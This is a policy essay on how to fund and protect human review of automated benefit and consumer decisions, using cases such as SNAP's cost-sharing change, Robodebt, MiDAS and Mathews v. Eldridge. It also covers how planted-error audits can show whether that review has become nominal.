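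About 49% of the costs didn't vary with workload. An agency still has to maintain its computers and check the quality of its decisions when claims fall, so a grant paid only per case would leave it short of money. Inflation can also erode the grant. The Niskanen Center's *Getting the job done on unemployment insurance* (2024) finds that the real value of the base grants has shrunk. A review budget should therefore combine a fixed amount with a payment per case, and both should rise with wages.

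### A match that fell by half

With matching funds, one government pays a share of whatever another spends. The federal government paid half of what states spent on running SNAP until 1 October 2026, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 cut its share to a quarter. NPR's *SNAP's funding model is starting to change* (2026) reported that day that states would start to pay more of the cost. The US Agriculture Department's memo *Section 10106 Administrative Cost Sharing* (2026) says the law doesn't allow a waiver. In June, the department also published a *Proposed Rule* (2026) to write the lower share into its regulations.

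The change raises the state's share of a $100,000 reviewer's cost from $50,000 to $75,000, so dismissing that reviewer saves the state 50% more than before. A state that keeps its contribution at $5 million can now fund an operation of about $6.7 million, down from $10 million. If it cut all posts by the same proportion, a team of ten reviewers would shrink to fewer than seven, a slightly larger cut than in the earlier staffing example.

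Maryland expects its share of SNAP administrative costs to rise from about $115 million to $172.5 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. The Congressional Budget Office expects the lower federal match to cut federal funding nationwide by nearly $25 billion through 2034, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*.

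The same law gave states more work. An official in Franklin County, Ohio, told The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) that staff would probably have to check the newly required documents by hand until the county's computer system could handle them.

States have not responded simply by cutting staff, largely because the law also gives them a strong financial reason to spend money on finding payment errors. From October 2027, most states in which at least 6% of SNAP payments are wrong must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits. For Maryland, 15% would be about $240 million a year, roughly four times its extra administrative cost.

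*State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*, from the American Public Human Services Association, reports a survey of 39 states in May and June 2026. Twenty-two had added staff or were considering it, and 32 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce errors. But 15 had put less effort into paying benefits on time, and 16 saw a hiring freeze or reduced hiring as a risk once they have to share the cost of benefits. The survey ended before the federal match fell in October, so it doesn't show how states have responded since.

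Arizona laid off about 500 employees in summer 2025, including about 160 who decided eligibility for benefits, as federal grants expired and the state expected further cuts, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). In December the governor allocated $7.5 million to hire more than 100 workers and pay for overtime to clear the backlog. In April 2026 the state still had about 60 fewer eligibility workers than before the layoffs. FRAC also blames a 2021 state tax cut, so the federal changes explain only part of the staffing losses.

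Michigan has given its caseworkers an AI tool that reviews cases before benefits are paid. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) links this plan to the new error penalties. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake (2026) reports that the tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. At $40 an hour, that amount would pay for about 13 minutes of a caseworker's time per case. Nevada has spent about $1 million on software that ranks cases by risk, and West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product.

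The lower match doesn't itself favour software over people. According to USDA's memo, the 25% rate also applies to technology projects the department had already approved. The error penalties seem to explain more of the states' interest in AI. Michigan says an employee still makes every decision, but it hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

One of Blake's interviewees points out that the main error rate doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly refused. A state can therefore lower that rate by checking payments more carefully while it cuts the staff who reconsider refusals. A funder who wants to protect those staff has to pay for their work specifically. In Medicaid, the federal government pays 90% of the cost of building eligibility systems but only 50% of most other administrative costs. Congress could set a similarly high rate for reviewing automated refusals.

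### A floor under spending

Maintenance of effort is a funding condition that forbids the recipient to cut its own spending below a set level. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which pays part of states' special education costs, includes this condition. If a state spends less of its own money on special education than it did the year before, its federal funding falls by the same amount.

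Texas spent $33.3 million less in fiscal year 2012 than the year before. It argued that its formula followed pupils' needs and that those needs had fallen. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the penalty, reasoning that Texas's approach would reward a state for underestimating its pupils' needs. An agency that had dismissed its reviewers might similarly argue that better software had left them less to do. A spending floor would stop the agency from acting on that claim without evidence.

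School districts face a similar floor, but they may go below it when special-education staff retire or resign. If a review budget had this exception, an agency could shrink the team by not replacing people who left. The federal government can also waive the state-level floor after a sudden fall in revenue, as it did for several states after the 2008 financial crisis. Such a waiver makes sense for a state that has run out of money, but in a review budget it would suspend the protection in the years when reviewers are most likely to lose their jobs.

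A floor based on last year's spending also discourages temporary improvements, because an agency that hires five extra reviewers to clear a backlog may have to keep paying for them. School districts can avoid part of this problem by showing that they spent as much per pupil as before. The floor for a review budget could likewise be spending per automated refusal, adjusted for inflation.

The penalty takes money from the service that the floor protects. If a benefits agency cut $285,000 from its review team and lost another $285,000 in federal funding, it would have even less money for reviewers. The threat of the penalty discourages cuts, but if the agency cuts anyway, claimants may be the ones harmed.

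### A trigger that nobody wants to pull

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. The companies didn't want their fees to replace tax money, so Congress added a trigger clause that lets the FDA keep the fees only if its general funding stays above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of that funding on drug review.

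A legislature could attach the same condition to money that an agency makes from automation. Michigan's legislature, for example, could have let the state's unemployment agency keep the penalties from MiDAS's fraud findings only while the agency's spending on human review stayed above a baseline. Dismissing the reviewers would have put that income at risk.

Enforcing a trigger clause can do more damage than the original cut. If Congress fell slightly short of the FDA's baseline, the agency would lose more than $1 billion a year in fees and presumably have to lay off many of the scientists the clause protects. In the first years after 2002, Congress provided less money than a similar clause for medical devices required. It relaxed that clause in 2005 rather than let the fees lapse. A gradual penalty, such as a loss of $2 in penalty income for every $1 an agency cuts from review, would be easier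 to enforce.

### Fees that stay in one office

The US Patent Office covers its costs, including examiners' pay, with fees from applicants and patent owners. For years, Congress let the office spend only part of the fees it collected and used the rest elsewhere. A 2011 law created a reserve fund for any fees above the office's annual appropriation. Only the patent office can use this money, but Congress still has to authorise the spending.

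The fund has not fully protected the office. In 2013 automatic federal spending cuts stopped the office from using about $148 million in fees, even though the money hadn't come from taxpayers. The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 also applied to the office. A review team with its own income could face the same problems, so a law that protects the team's money should also let the agency fill its posts.

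Fee income can also influence decisions. Much of the patent office's income comes from renewal fees, which owners pay only on granted patents, so the office has a financial reason to grant more. WISeR's contractors have the opposite incentive, because they earn money from refusals. A review team's income should therefore not depend on whether it confirms or overturns a decision.

Organizations should not fund reviews by charging the people who object to decisions. From 2013, the UK charged workers up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal. The number of cases fell by about two-thirds, and the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. A similar charge for challenging a benefit decision would keep claimants away and so reduce the need for reviewers.

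### Charging the deployer for each outside case

A deployer can instead pay a fee each time someone appeals one of its decisions to an external reviewer. The fee funds the review and gives the deployer a reason to correct mistakes before they reach the reviewer.

American health insurers already pay for independent medical review under federal rules. States may charge the patient no more than $25, which is refunded if the patient wins. The reviewer's decision binds the insurer. In California, the state regulator collects fees from insurers to fund the system.

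The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms. A firm usually has eight weeks to answer a complaint before the customer can go to the Ombudsman. In the 2025–26 financial year, firms got three free cases and generally paid £650 for each one after that, even if they won. A firm can often avoid the fee by correcting its mistake within the eight weeks, so it has a financial reason to review complaints carefully.

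A hypothetical example can show how high the fee must be to matter. Suppose a lender's software refuses 4,000 requests a year to refund a £50 charge, and 1,000 of these refusals are wrong. One reviewer, who costs £40,000 a year, checks all the refusals and corrects 600 errors. Dismissing the reviewer would save the lender £70,000 a year, including £30,000 in refunds. But some of those 600 customers would then complain to the Ombudsman, and each would cost the lender the £50 refund plus the fee.

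| Share of the 600 who go to the Ombudsman | Lender's result from dismissing the reviewer, no fee | The same, with a £650 fee | Fee at which the cut stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £69,700 gain | £65,800 gain | about £11,600 |
| 5% | £68,500 gain | £49,000 gain | about £2,280 |
| 10% | £67,000 gain | £28,000 gain | about £1,120 |
| 20% | £64,000 gain | £14,000 loss | about £530 |

The table leaves out the three free cases, the lender's own time and cases that customers lose. With a £650 fee, it is cheaper for the lender to keep its reviewer if at least about 17% of these customers would go to the Ombudsman. If they appealed at the same rate as HealthCare.gov customers, the fee would hardly affect the lender's choice. A regulator could raise the fee, but making the external route easier to find and use would probably do more good, since this also helps the customers who take it.

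A high fee can also encourage bad claims. If an outside case costs the lender £650, it can save money by paying a £50 claim it believes is wrong instead of defending its decision. Companies that bring complaints in bulk can exploit this. Since April 2025, the Ombudsman has charged these companies and other professional representatives too, while customers who complain for themselves still pay nothing.

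Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar system to online platforms. Users can appeal the removal of a post or the suspension of an account to a certified dispute body, whether a person or software made the decision. Users pay little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. If the platform wins, it can't recover its own costs from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, charged platforms €95 per case when it launched in 2024.

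This could discourage a platform from cutting its appeals team. But an Article 21 decision doesn't bind the platform, which can pay the fee and still leave the account suspended after a proper review. Binding decisions, as in American medical review, would give the platform a stronger reason to get its own decisions right.

### Paying for reviewers before buying the software

A deployer can most easily protect human review before it buys the system, while it still has to justify the purchase. The UK Treasury already expects departments to estimate a project's costs over its whole life. For an automated decision system, those costs should include the reviewers, their training and the phone calls they need to make.

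An agency might want to replace 30 caseworkers, who cost $95,000 each a year, with software that costs $475,000 a year. The business case shows an annual saving of $2,375,000. If the agency needs ten reviewers at the same salary to check the software's refusals, the real saving is $1,425,000. The purchase may still be worthwhile, but the agency can no longer count the reviewers' salaries as savings and later find that it can't afford them.

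SNAP has a process that could enforce this. States must get federal approval for the planning documents behind many of their technology projects, and USDA's memo told them to update the budgets in those documents to reflect the lower match. The department could also require each plan to state how many reviewers the system needs and who will pay them. Green similarly proposes that agencies show in advance that human oversight works, but a successful test with ten reviewers would not guarantee their salaries three years later.

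The contract could limit the software's refusals to the number the current team can properly review. If the agency in the staffing example dismissed three of its ten reviewers, it would have to have people decide 6,000 cases a year through another process or leave those cases unresolved. Leaving them unresolved would hurt new applicants, so the contract should specify what happens to them. HMRC used a simple version of this limit when it capped the weekly number of new Child Benefit cases.

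An agency could also reserve a fixed share of the savings from automation to pay reviewers. Many American cities have a similar rule for public art, setting aside about 1% of the cost of a public building, a practice that Philadelphia began in 1959. In the example above, 40% of the $2,375,000 saving would pay for exactly ten reviewers. But if the software saved only half as much as expected, the same share would pay for only five, even though the number of refusals hadn't changed. The agency should therefore calculate the number of reviewers from the caseload and use the savings only to pay them.

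### What earmarks can't protect

A legislature can usually repeal its own earmark. Congress halved the SNAP match with one budget law and relaxed the medical-device trigger when it became inconvenient. Case fees are somewhat safer from annual budget cuts because deployers pay them, but a legislature can abolish those too. An earmark still means that a minister has to propose removing the protection in public. Without one, a manager can cut review by leaving posts vacant and telling no one.

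Funding rules also protect spending on review more easily than its quality. An agency could meet a spending floor by hiring ten reviewers who have no authority to change a result, or by giving three reviewers higher-paid titles. If the funder pays per case, the agency can earn more when reviewers rush. The funder should pay only for reviews by people who can override the automated decision, and should test a sample of their work to see how many errors they catch.

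The hardest objection to answer is that protecting reviewers can take staff from other services. After the drug fees began, staffing for some of the FDA's other work fell, and GAO reported in 2002 that the required minimum spending on drug review had contributed. In a benefits agency, protecting reviewers could mean dismissing the people who answer the phone and pass on facts that the reviewers need.

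A narrow earmark only slightly deepens cuts to other services. If an agency with a $20 million budget protects $1 million for review and then has to cut $2 million, its other services lose about 10.5% instead of 10%. If earmarks already protect half of the budget, the rest loses 20%. A legislature with many earmarks should therefore be reluctant to add another, and may do better to limit how many refusals the software can issue. If it does add one, it could define review broadly enough to include the interviews and phone calls that reviewers rely on.

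## Proving that review has become nominal and challenging the cut

An agency can keep an earmarked review budget, or even a full review team, and still run only nominal reviews. To find out whether reviews are nominal, someone has to measure how many of the software's errors the reviewers correct. A claimant who goes to court will need the same figures, because judges rarely treat job cuts as proof that decisions got worse.

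### Numbers that can mislead

Most case software records when a reviewer opens and closes a file, so time per case is easy to collect. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds needed no further analysis, but most averages are harder to interpret. A team that averages 12 minutes may spend an hour on one case in ten and less than seven minutes on each of the others. The share of cases that reviewers close faster than anyone could read the file is more informative than the average. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else, so an investigator should also check which documents they opened and whether they phoned anyone.

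A growing backlog usually means too few reviewers for the caseload. A shrinking backlog may mean that there are enough reviewers, or that they are clearing cases quickly by agreeing with every decision. The US Board of Immigration Appeals decided cases faster after 2002 but also ruled for asylum seekers less often. An agency can also shorten its queue by closing requests as withdrawn or invalid, so it helps to check how each case was closed.

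The number of reviewers per 1,000 decisions allows comparison between years. In the earlier staffing example, a cut from ten reviewers to seven lowers it from 0.5 to 0.35. A deployer can inflate this figure by counting supervisors, trainees and people who spend half the day on other work. Hours of casework are harder to inflate, and dividing them by the caseload gives the most time each case could have received on average. Large online platforms in the EU already have to publish enough about their moderators for a rough version of this calculation.

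Few people appeal, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that most first decisions are bad. A low rate may mean that the decisions are good, or that appeals can't correct the errors, as with Australia's aged-care tool. A deployer can also lower the rate by conceding strong appeals just before the hearing, so they never count as reversals.

### Overrides and errors

An override rate means little until someone compares it with the software's error rate. Suppose software makes 50,000 decisions a year, and an independent check of a random sample suggests that 6% of them, or 3,000, are wrong. Reviewers override 0.4%, or 200. Even if every override corrects a real error, reviewers catch just under 7% of the errors. If 50 of the overrides were mistakes, reviewers catch 5%.

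The highest possible catch rate is the override rate divided by the error rate, which is itself an estimate. If the checkers found 24 errors in a sample of 400, the true error rate is probably between 4% and 9%. The highest possible catch rate is then between 5% and 10%, which is poor even at the top of the range.

The checkers have to test the software's results from before the reviewers saw them, since the final decisions no longer contain the errors that reviewers corrected. They also shouldn't know which results the reviewers overrode. A manager can't fix a low override rate by requiring reviewers to override 6% of cases, because reviewers could meet that quota by overriding the wrong ones.

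### Planting errors

A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly. An auditor takes closed cases whose correct outcome nobody disputes, alters some so that the software's result is wrong, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary queue. The auditor also includes some correct results to see how often reviewers wrongly change them, and removes all the test cases before any letter goes out. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

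If reviewers find 35 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 26% and 45% (a 95% confidence interval). If they find 140 of 400, the range narrows to between 30% and 40%. The smaller test is enough to refute a claim that reviewers catch most errors.

To show that a budget cut caused a poor test result, you need a result from before the cut. If the team found 50 of 100 planted errors before and 35 after, its catch rate has probably fallen, but the drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. A drop from 45 to 35 could easily be chance. Before any cut, an agency that plans to dismiss reviewers should run the test, and a union that expects the cut should ask for it.

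The score depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. A manager who wants a good score could plant errors that anyone can spot, such as a date of birth in the future. Errors that earlier appeals exposed make a fairer test. The planted cases should also be a small part of the queue, because people look harder when they expect to find errors.

A file test can't show whether a reviewer would discover a fact that was never in the file, such as the hospital stay behind a wrongly stopped Child Benefit payment. To test this, the auditor needs someone to pose as the claimant and record whether the reviewer calls.

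At 45 minutes a case, reviewing 100 planted errors takes 75 hours and reviewing a random sample of 400 cases takes another 300 hours. Together they take a quarter of one reviewer's working year. An overloaded team will resent the extra work. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, reviewers will soon warn each other about the planted errors.

### Who could do the measuring

The deployer has the files and could start checking them immediately, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims during the pandemic and worked with Google on a model that released some of the delayed payments. An official later said the model "made no mistakes", but state auditors projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% over the six months the agency used it.

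Ho and colleagues, who describe the case, caution that these rates are hard to compare with those of human deciders. Under a federal quality measure, 29% to 33% of decisions have faults, but the measure also counts flaws such as an inadequate explanation. The model also didn't refuse anyone's benefits. But the agency had tested the model only before launch and rejected the auditors' call for continuous testing.

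Auditors may return to a programme only once in several years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed more permanent safeguards. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the Australian government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their automated processes in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its fairness, bias and usability.

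Neither recommendation covers reviewers' time or numbers. A monitoring body could still test catch rates as part of its work on fairness, but an agency might object that staffing is outside the body's remit. A law that creates such a body should explicitly give it this power.

The government accepted both recommendations but has not finished implementing either. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing". Officials spoke to 46 stakeholders in the consultation on 17.1, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes, and in August 2025 the department was still promising to use what it had heard. BTW Media reports that important parts of the work were still ongoing in the government's March 2026 update. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government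 has since given the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework.

On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create the framework by law. In her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework still doesn't exist more than two years after the Royal Commission called for it. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes the bill as implementing both recommendations. The bill would require human override for high-risk decisions. It would also let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit automated systems, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX, a website that tracks the Australian Parliament, records no progress after the day the bill was introduced. A private member's bill seldom passes without government support.

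The Ombudsman would need staff for this. As Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus announced remote access to agency records for the Ombudsman's office, with A$2.3 million over four years and A$700,000 a year afterwards for complaints and systemic investigations. If each investigator cost A$150,000 a year, the continuing funding would pay for fewer than five. The Ombudsman would also need to know which agencies automate decisions. iTnews reports that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to do so and found that only four disclosed doing it.

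The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. The slow progress on recommendation 17.2 fits that criticism. A clearer right to review helps someone who already suspects an error, but an auditor could find errors nobody has noticed.

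### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have an implied duty to measure their error rates. Courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires partly by weighing the risk of a wrong decision. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't say what that risk is, so in their view, adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They also expect evaluation to improve accuracy more than individual appeals do, because an appeal usually corrects one case without changing the system.

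Their precedent is the telephone help line that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, started in 1974 to answer taxpayers' questions. Four years later, a congressional committee asked GAO to find out whether callers got through and got correct answers. In GAO's first, small audit, the IRS answered about 96% of calls, after an average wait of a minute, and 87% of its answers were correct. Callers whose harder questions went to a specialist got a correct answer only 79% of the time.

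GAO kept testing while the IRS disputed its methods. In 1988 the IRS set up its own programme of test calls, which GAO checked the next year and found reliable. The IRS still reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and by its own count it now answers about nine in ten tax-law questions correctly.

The IRS also tested people and software together in a 1989 pilot, in which a program guided staff through the questions to ask each caller. Accuracy seemed to improve by 21%, but GAO objected that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all. OMB, the White House budget office, then refused to fund the experiment further without more tests. A budget office could ask for the same kind of evidence before it counts the savings from dismissing reviewers.

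A tax question is easier to test than a disability claim, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. But even a crude test can be revealing. In 2021, researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices and found, without needing access to any agency's files, that fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

An agency might fairly complain that this proposal holds software to a standard its human staff never had to meet. Ho and colleagues take the point seriously, since heavy testing rules could leave claimants dependent on a slow and inaccurate office. They would match the test to the stakes, exempt small pilots with good safeguards, and put more weight on continuous measurement than on tests before launch. They also concede that no existing law spells out the duty they describe.

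Ho and colleagues write mainly about agencies that adopt new software. But a budget cut can change the accuracy of decisions even when the software stays the same, so an evaluation done with ten reviewers is little evidence of how accurate decisions will be with seven. Their proposal would protect review only if an agency repeated the evaluation when it changed the staffing.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and the price of a safeguard

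The test behind their argument comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court narrowed *Goldberg v. Kelly*. George Eldridge received disability benefits. Officials sent him a questionnaire, read his doctors' reports, concluded that he was no longer disabled and stopped the payments. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

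1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

The Court considered Eldridge's interest weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and someone who lost them might qualify for welfare. It thought errors were less likely in decisions based on medical reports than in those based on disputed testimony. It also reasoned that spending on extra hearings may in the end leave less money for deserving recipients, though it said cost alone is not decisive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

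The parties also argued about reversal rates, which were 58.6% for decisions appealed to a hearing and 3.3% overall. The Court declined to rest its decision on either figure. A planted-error test or an independent sample would have been much better evidence of the risk.

To apply the three factors to a staffing cut, suppose that the 20,000 decisions in the earlier example would end benefits people already receive. The private interest is strong if the money pays for food or rent. With ten reviewers, 480 wrong terminations a year go uncorrected, or 2.4% of all decisions. With seven, the number is 816, or 4.1%. As calculated earlier, keeping the three posts would cost about $850 for each extra error corrected. A court would find it hard to call that cost excessive if a typical error costs a family several months of benefits.

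At a catch rate of 20%, that cost rises to about $2,970, and the government's case looks much better. The second factor thus depends on the catch rate, and if the claimant can't show what it is, the court has to guess.

The agency would also reply that *Mathews* is about which procedures people are owed, and that everyone can still get a hearing afterwards. This argument is serious because a judge can comfortably order an agency to have a person read each file before it stops a payment, but will hesitate to order it to employ ten people. The claimant's better answer is that *Mathews* itself requires courts to consider how a procedure works across cases generally, so a review that exists on paper but catches 5% of errors should carry little weight.

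### Attacking the procedure instead of the dismissals

A federal court can also set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave a reason that its own evidence contradicts. An agency that dismissed its reviewers because the software was accurate, without ever having measured its accuracy, would be vulnerable to this claim. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that courts are generally reluctant to order agencies to carry out studies. Courts are more willing to intervene when an agency ignores a relevant study it already has, which is another reason to record the catch rate before the cut.

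Claimants have had more success challenging the way an agency decides cases than challenging the dismissals themselves. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a programme for disabled children in the Southwest and moved the resources elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that courts can't review how an agency divides up a lump sum from Congress. In July 2025, the Court lifted an order that had blocked large-scale federal layoffs while a lawsuit continued, without deciding whether any particular agency's plan was lawful.

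In Idaho, a formula set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults on Medicaid with developmental disabilities. Around 2011 many budgets fell, some by as much as 30%, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The recipients sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal court blocked reductions while the case continued, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed that the notices hadn't properly explained the cuts. In 2016 the trial judge ruled that the formula itself violated due process. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it meant to use because of errors and gaps, then built the formula on the rest. The judge required the state to test the formula regularly, and the parties settled in 2017.

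The Arkansas home-care recipients won on narrower grounds. In early 2017 a county judge temporarily stopped the state from applying its algorithm to the people who had sued, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 the judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm, because the state hadn't given the public proper notice that it was replacing nurses' judgement with a formula. The recipients won fairly quickly, but the state could still adopt another assessment tool after following the right steps, and it did so in 2019.

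Idaho's recipients had to prove that the tool was unreliable, which took years of work on its data, while the Arkansas plaintiffs only had to prove that the state had skipped a required public notice step. Plaintiffs can use the Arkansas argument when an agency adopts a rule that removes human judgement, but not when a manager leaves review posts vacant, because no law requires public notice of a vacancy.

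### Two outcomes in Michigan

People whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud sued in both federal and state court. In the federal case, *Cahoo*, the due process claims survived an early attempt to dismiss them. But the judges refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because the agency had taken different things from them in different ways, and only four plaintiffs were left. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were immune from paying damages, because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful when people had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before losing any money, as these four had.

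Ho and colleagues observe that the federal litigation came down to the wording of notices and that the judges paid little attention to how the agency had designed and supervised its software. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a court to examine staffing.

The state case, *Bauserman*, went better for the claimants. The state had taken Grant Bauserman's tax refund and wages over a fraud he hadn't committed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could claim damages from the state itself for violating the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The state settled later that year for $20 million. Claimants in other states can't count on this result, because many state constitutions don't allow such damages.

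### When a deployer says it can't afford review

Under *Mathews*, cost helps determine which procedures people are entitled to. Once a right exists, a shortage of money is a much weaker excuse for denying it. In 1963 Memphis told the Supreme Court that it lacked the staff to desegregate its parks at once, and the Court replied that constitutional rights can't depend on whether it is cheaper to deny them. An agency with too few reviewers will therefore try to use cost to argue that people were never entitled to a fuller review.

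Missouri ran its food-aid programme with far too few staff. Applicants needed an interview, but many couldn't get one because nobody answered the phone or the line at the office was out of the door, and the state then refused them for not having been interviewed. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal judge ordered the state to improve and had its performance monitored, particularly whether it answered calls and offered interviews promptly, but didn't set the number of staff. Ho and colleagues treat the case as the reverse of Michigan's, because Missouri denied people due process without having automated its decisions.

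American courts have a stronger legal basis for ordering faster decisions when Congress has set a deadline. In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the Supreme Court threw out an order setting deadlines for disability appeals across Vermont, because Congress had considered such deadlines and declined to impose them. Medicare appeals do have a deadline, and hospitals sued in 2014 over a huge backlog. The health department argued that it lacked resources. An appeals court held in 2017 that a judge can't order an agency to do the impossible, but that the agency must prove that compliance is impossible. Congress then provided more money for hearings. In November 2018 the trial judge ordered the department to clear about 426,000 appeals in stages by the end of the 2022 fiscal year.

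Two British cases show how much the wording of a duty matters. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed Gloucestershire to consider its budget when it assessed how much home care a disabled man needed. A year later it stopped East Sussex from cutting a sick girl's home tuition from five hours a week to three to save money, because the law required "suitable education" and suitability had nothing to do with the council's finances. A duty to provide "meaningful" human involvement looks more like the second case, so a court is unlikely to accept a five-minute review as meaningful just because the agency can't afford a 20-minute one.

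The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to organise their courts and tribunals so that people get a decision within a reasonable time. It tolerates a temporary backlog if the state acts promptly, but not a chronic one. The duty concerns tribunals, not an agency's own staff, so it mostly protects external review. In August 2025 the CJEU rejected a similar excuse from Ireland, which had left asylum seekers without housing and argued that an unexpected influx had filled its shelters.

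The GDPR contains no exemption for deployers that can't afford reviewers, and a company would struggle to argue for one. Article 22 doesn't force anyone to use software to refuse credit or close accounts. If a deployer can't pay for the human intervention the law requires, it can let the software decide fewer cases.

### How quickly each remedy works

| Remedy | Speed | Whom it can help | Can it restore review? |
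|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one | The plaintiffs or their class | Yes, though courts order results more readily than staffing levels |
| Damages | Roughly five to ten years in Michigan and Australia | People already harmed | Only by making future cuts look expensive |
| Regulator's order | Months to years | Everyone the deployer decides about | Yes, and an EU regulator can ban the processing |
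| Ombudsman's finding | About six months for the aged-care tool | Everyone affected, if the agency agrees | Only by persuasion |
| Audit | Months, once an auditor takes an interest | Everyone, indirectly | No, but it supplies evidence for the other routes |

An injunction is the only remedy in the table that can keep money coming in during the dispute, so a claimant who faces eviction should usually try for one first. It is also the hardest to get without a lawyer. A complaint to a European data protection authority costs nothing, and the GDPR requires the deployer to show that it complies, so the complainant doesn't need to know the catch rate. The regulator can demand the logs, though a decision may take years, as it did in the Uber drivers' case.

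Damages are the last remedy to arrive. The Australian government agreed to the second Robodebt settlement in September 2025, ten years after the scheme began. ACOSS (2025), a welfare advocacy group, noted at the time that nobody responsible had yet been publicly held accountable. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. Parliament then passed a bill to exempt the payments from certain rules, and the bill completed its last recorded stage on 17 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

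Ombudsmen are quicker and can look at a whole system, but they depend on what the agency tells them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended better letters, more help for vulnerable people and a more gradual rollout. The department made improvements but kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years. In 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission found that a former official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that period, BTW Media reports.

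BTW Media argues that the warning signs were visible early, in complaints, tribunal outcomes and the number of people who never replied, but that nobody had to act on them. It proposes thresholds at which an agency must suspend the rule that produces the decisions. For example, a benefits agency could commit to stop issuing automated refusals if its reviewers find fewer than half of the errors planted to test them. That would work faster than a lawsuit, provided someone outside the agency runs the test and publishes the score.
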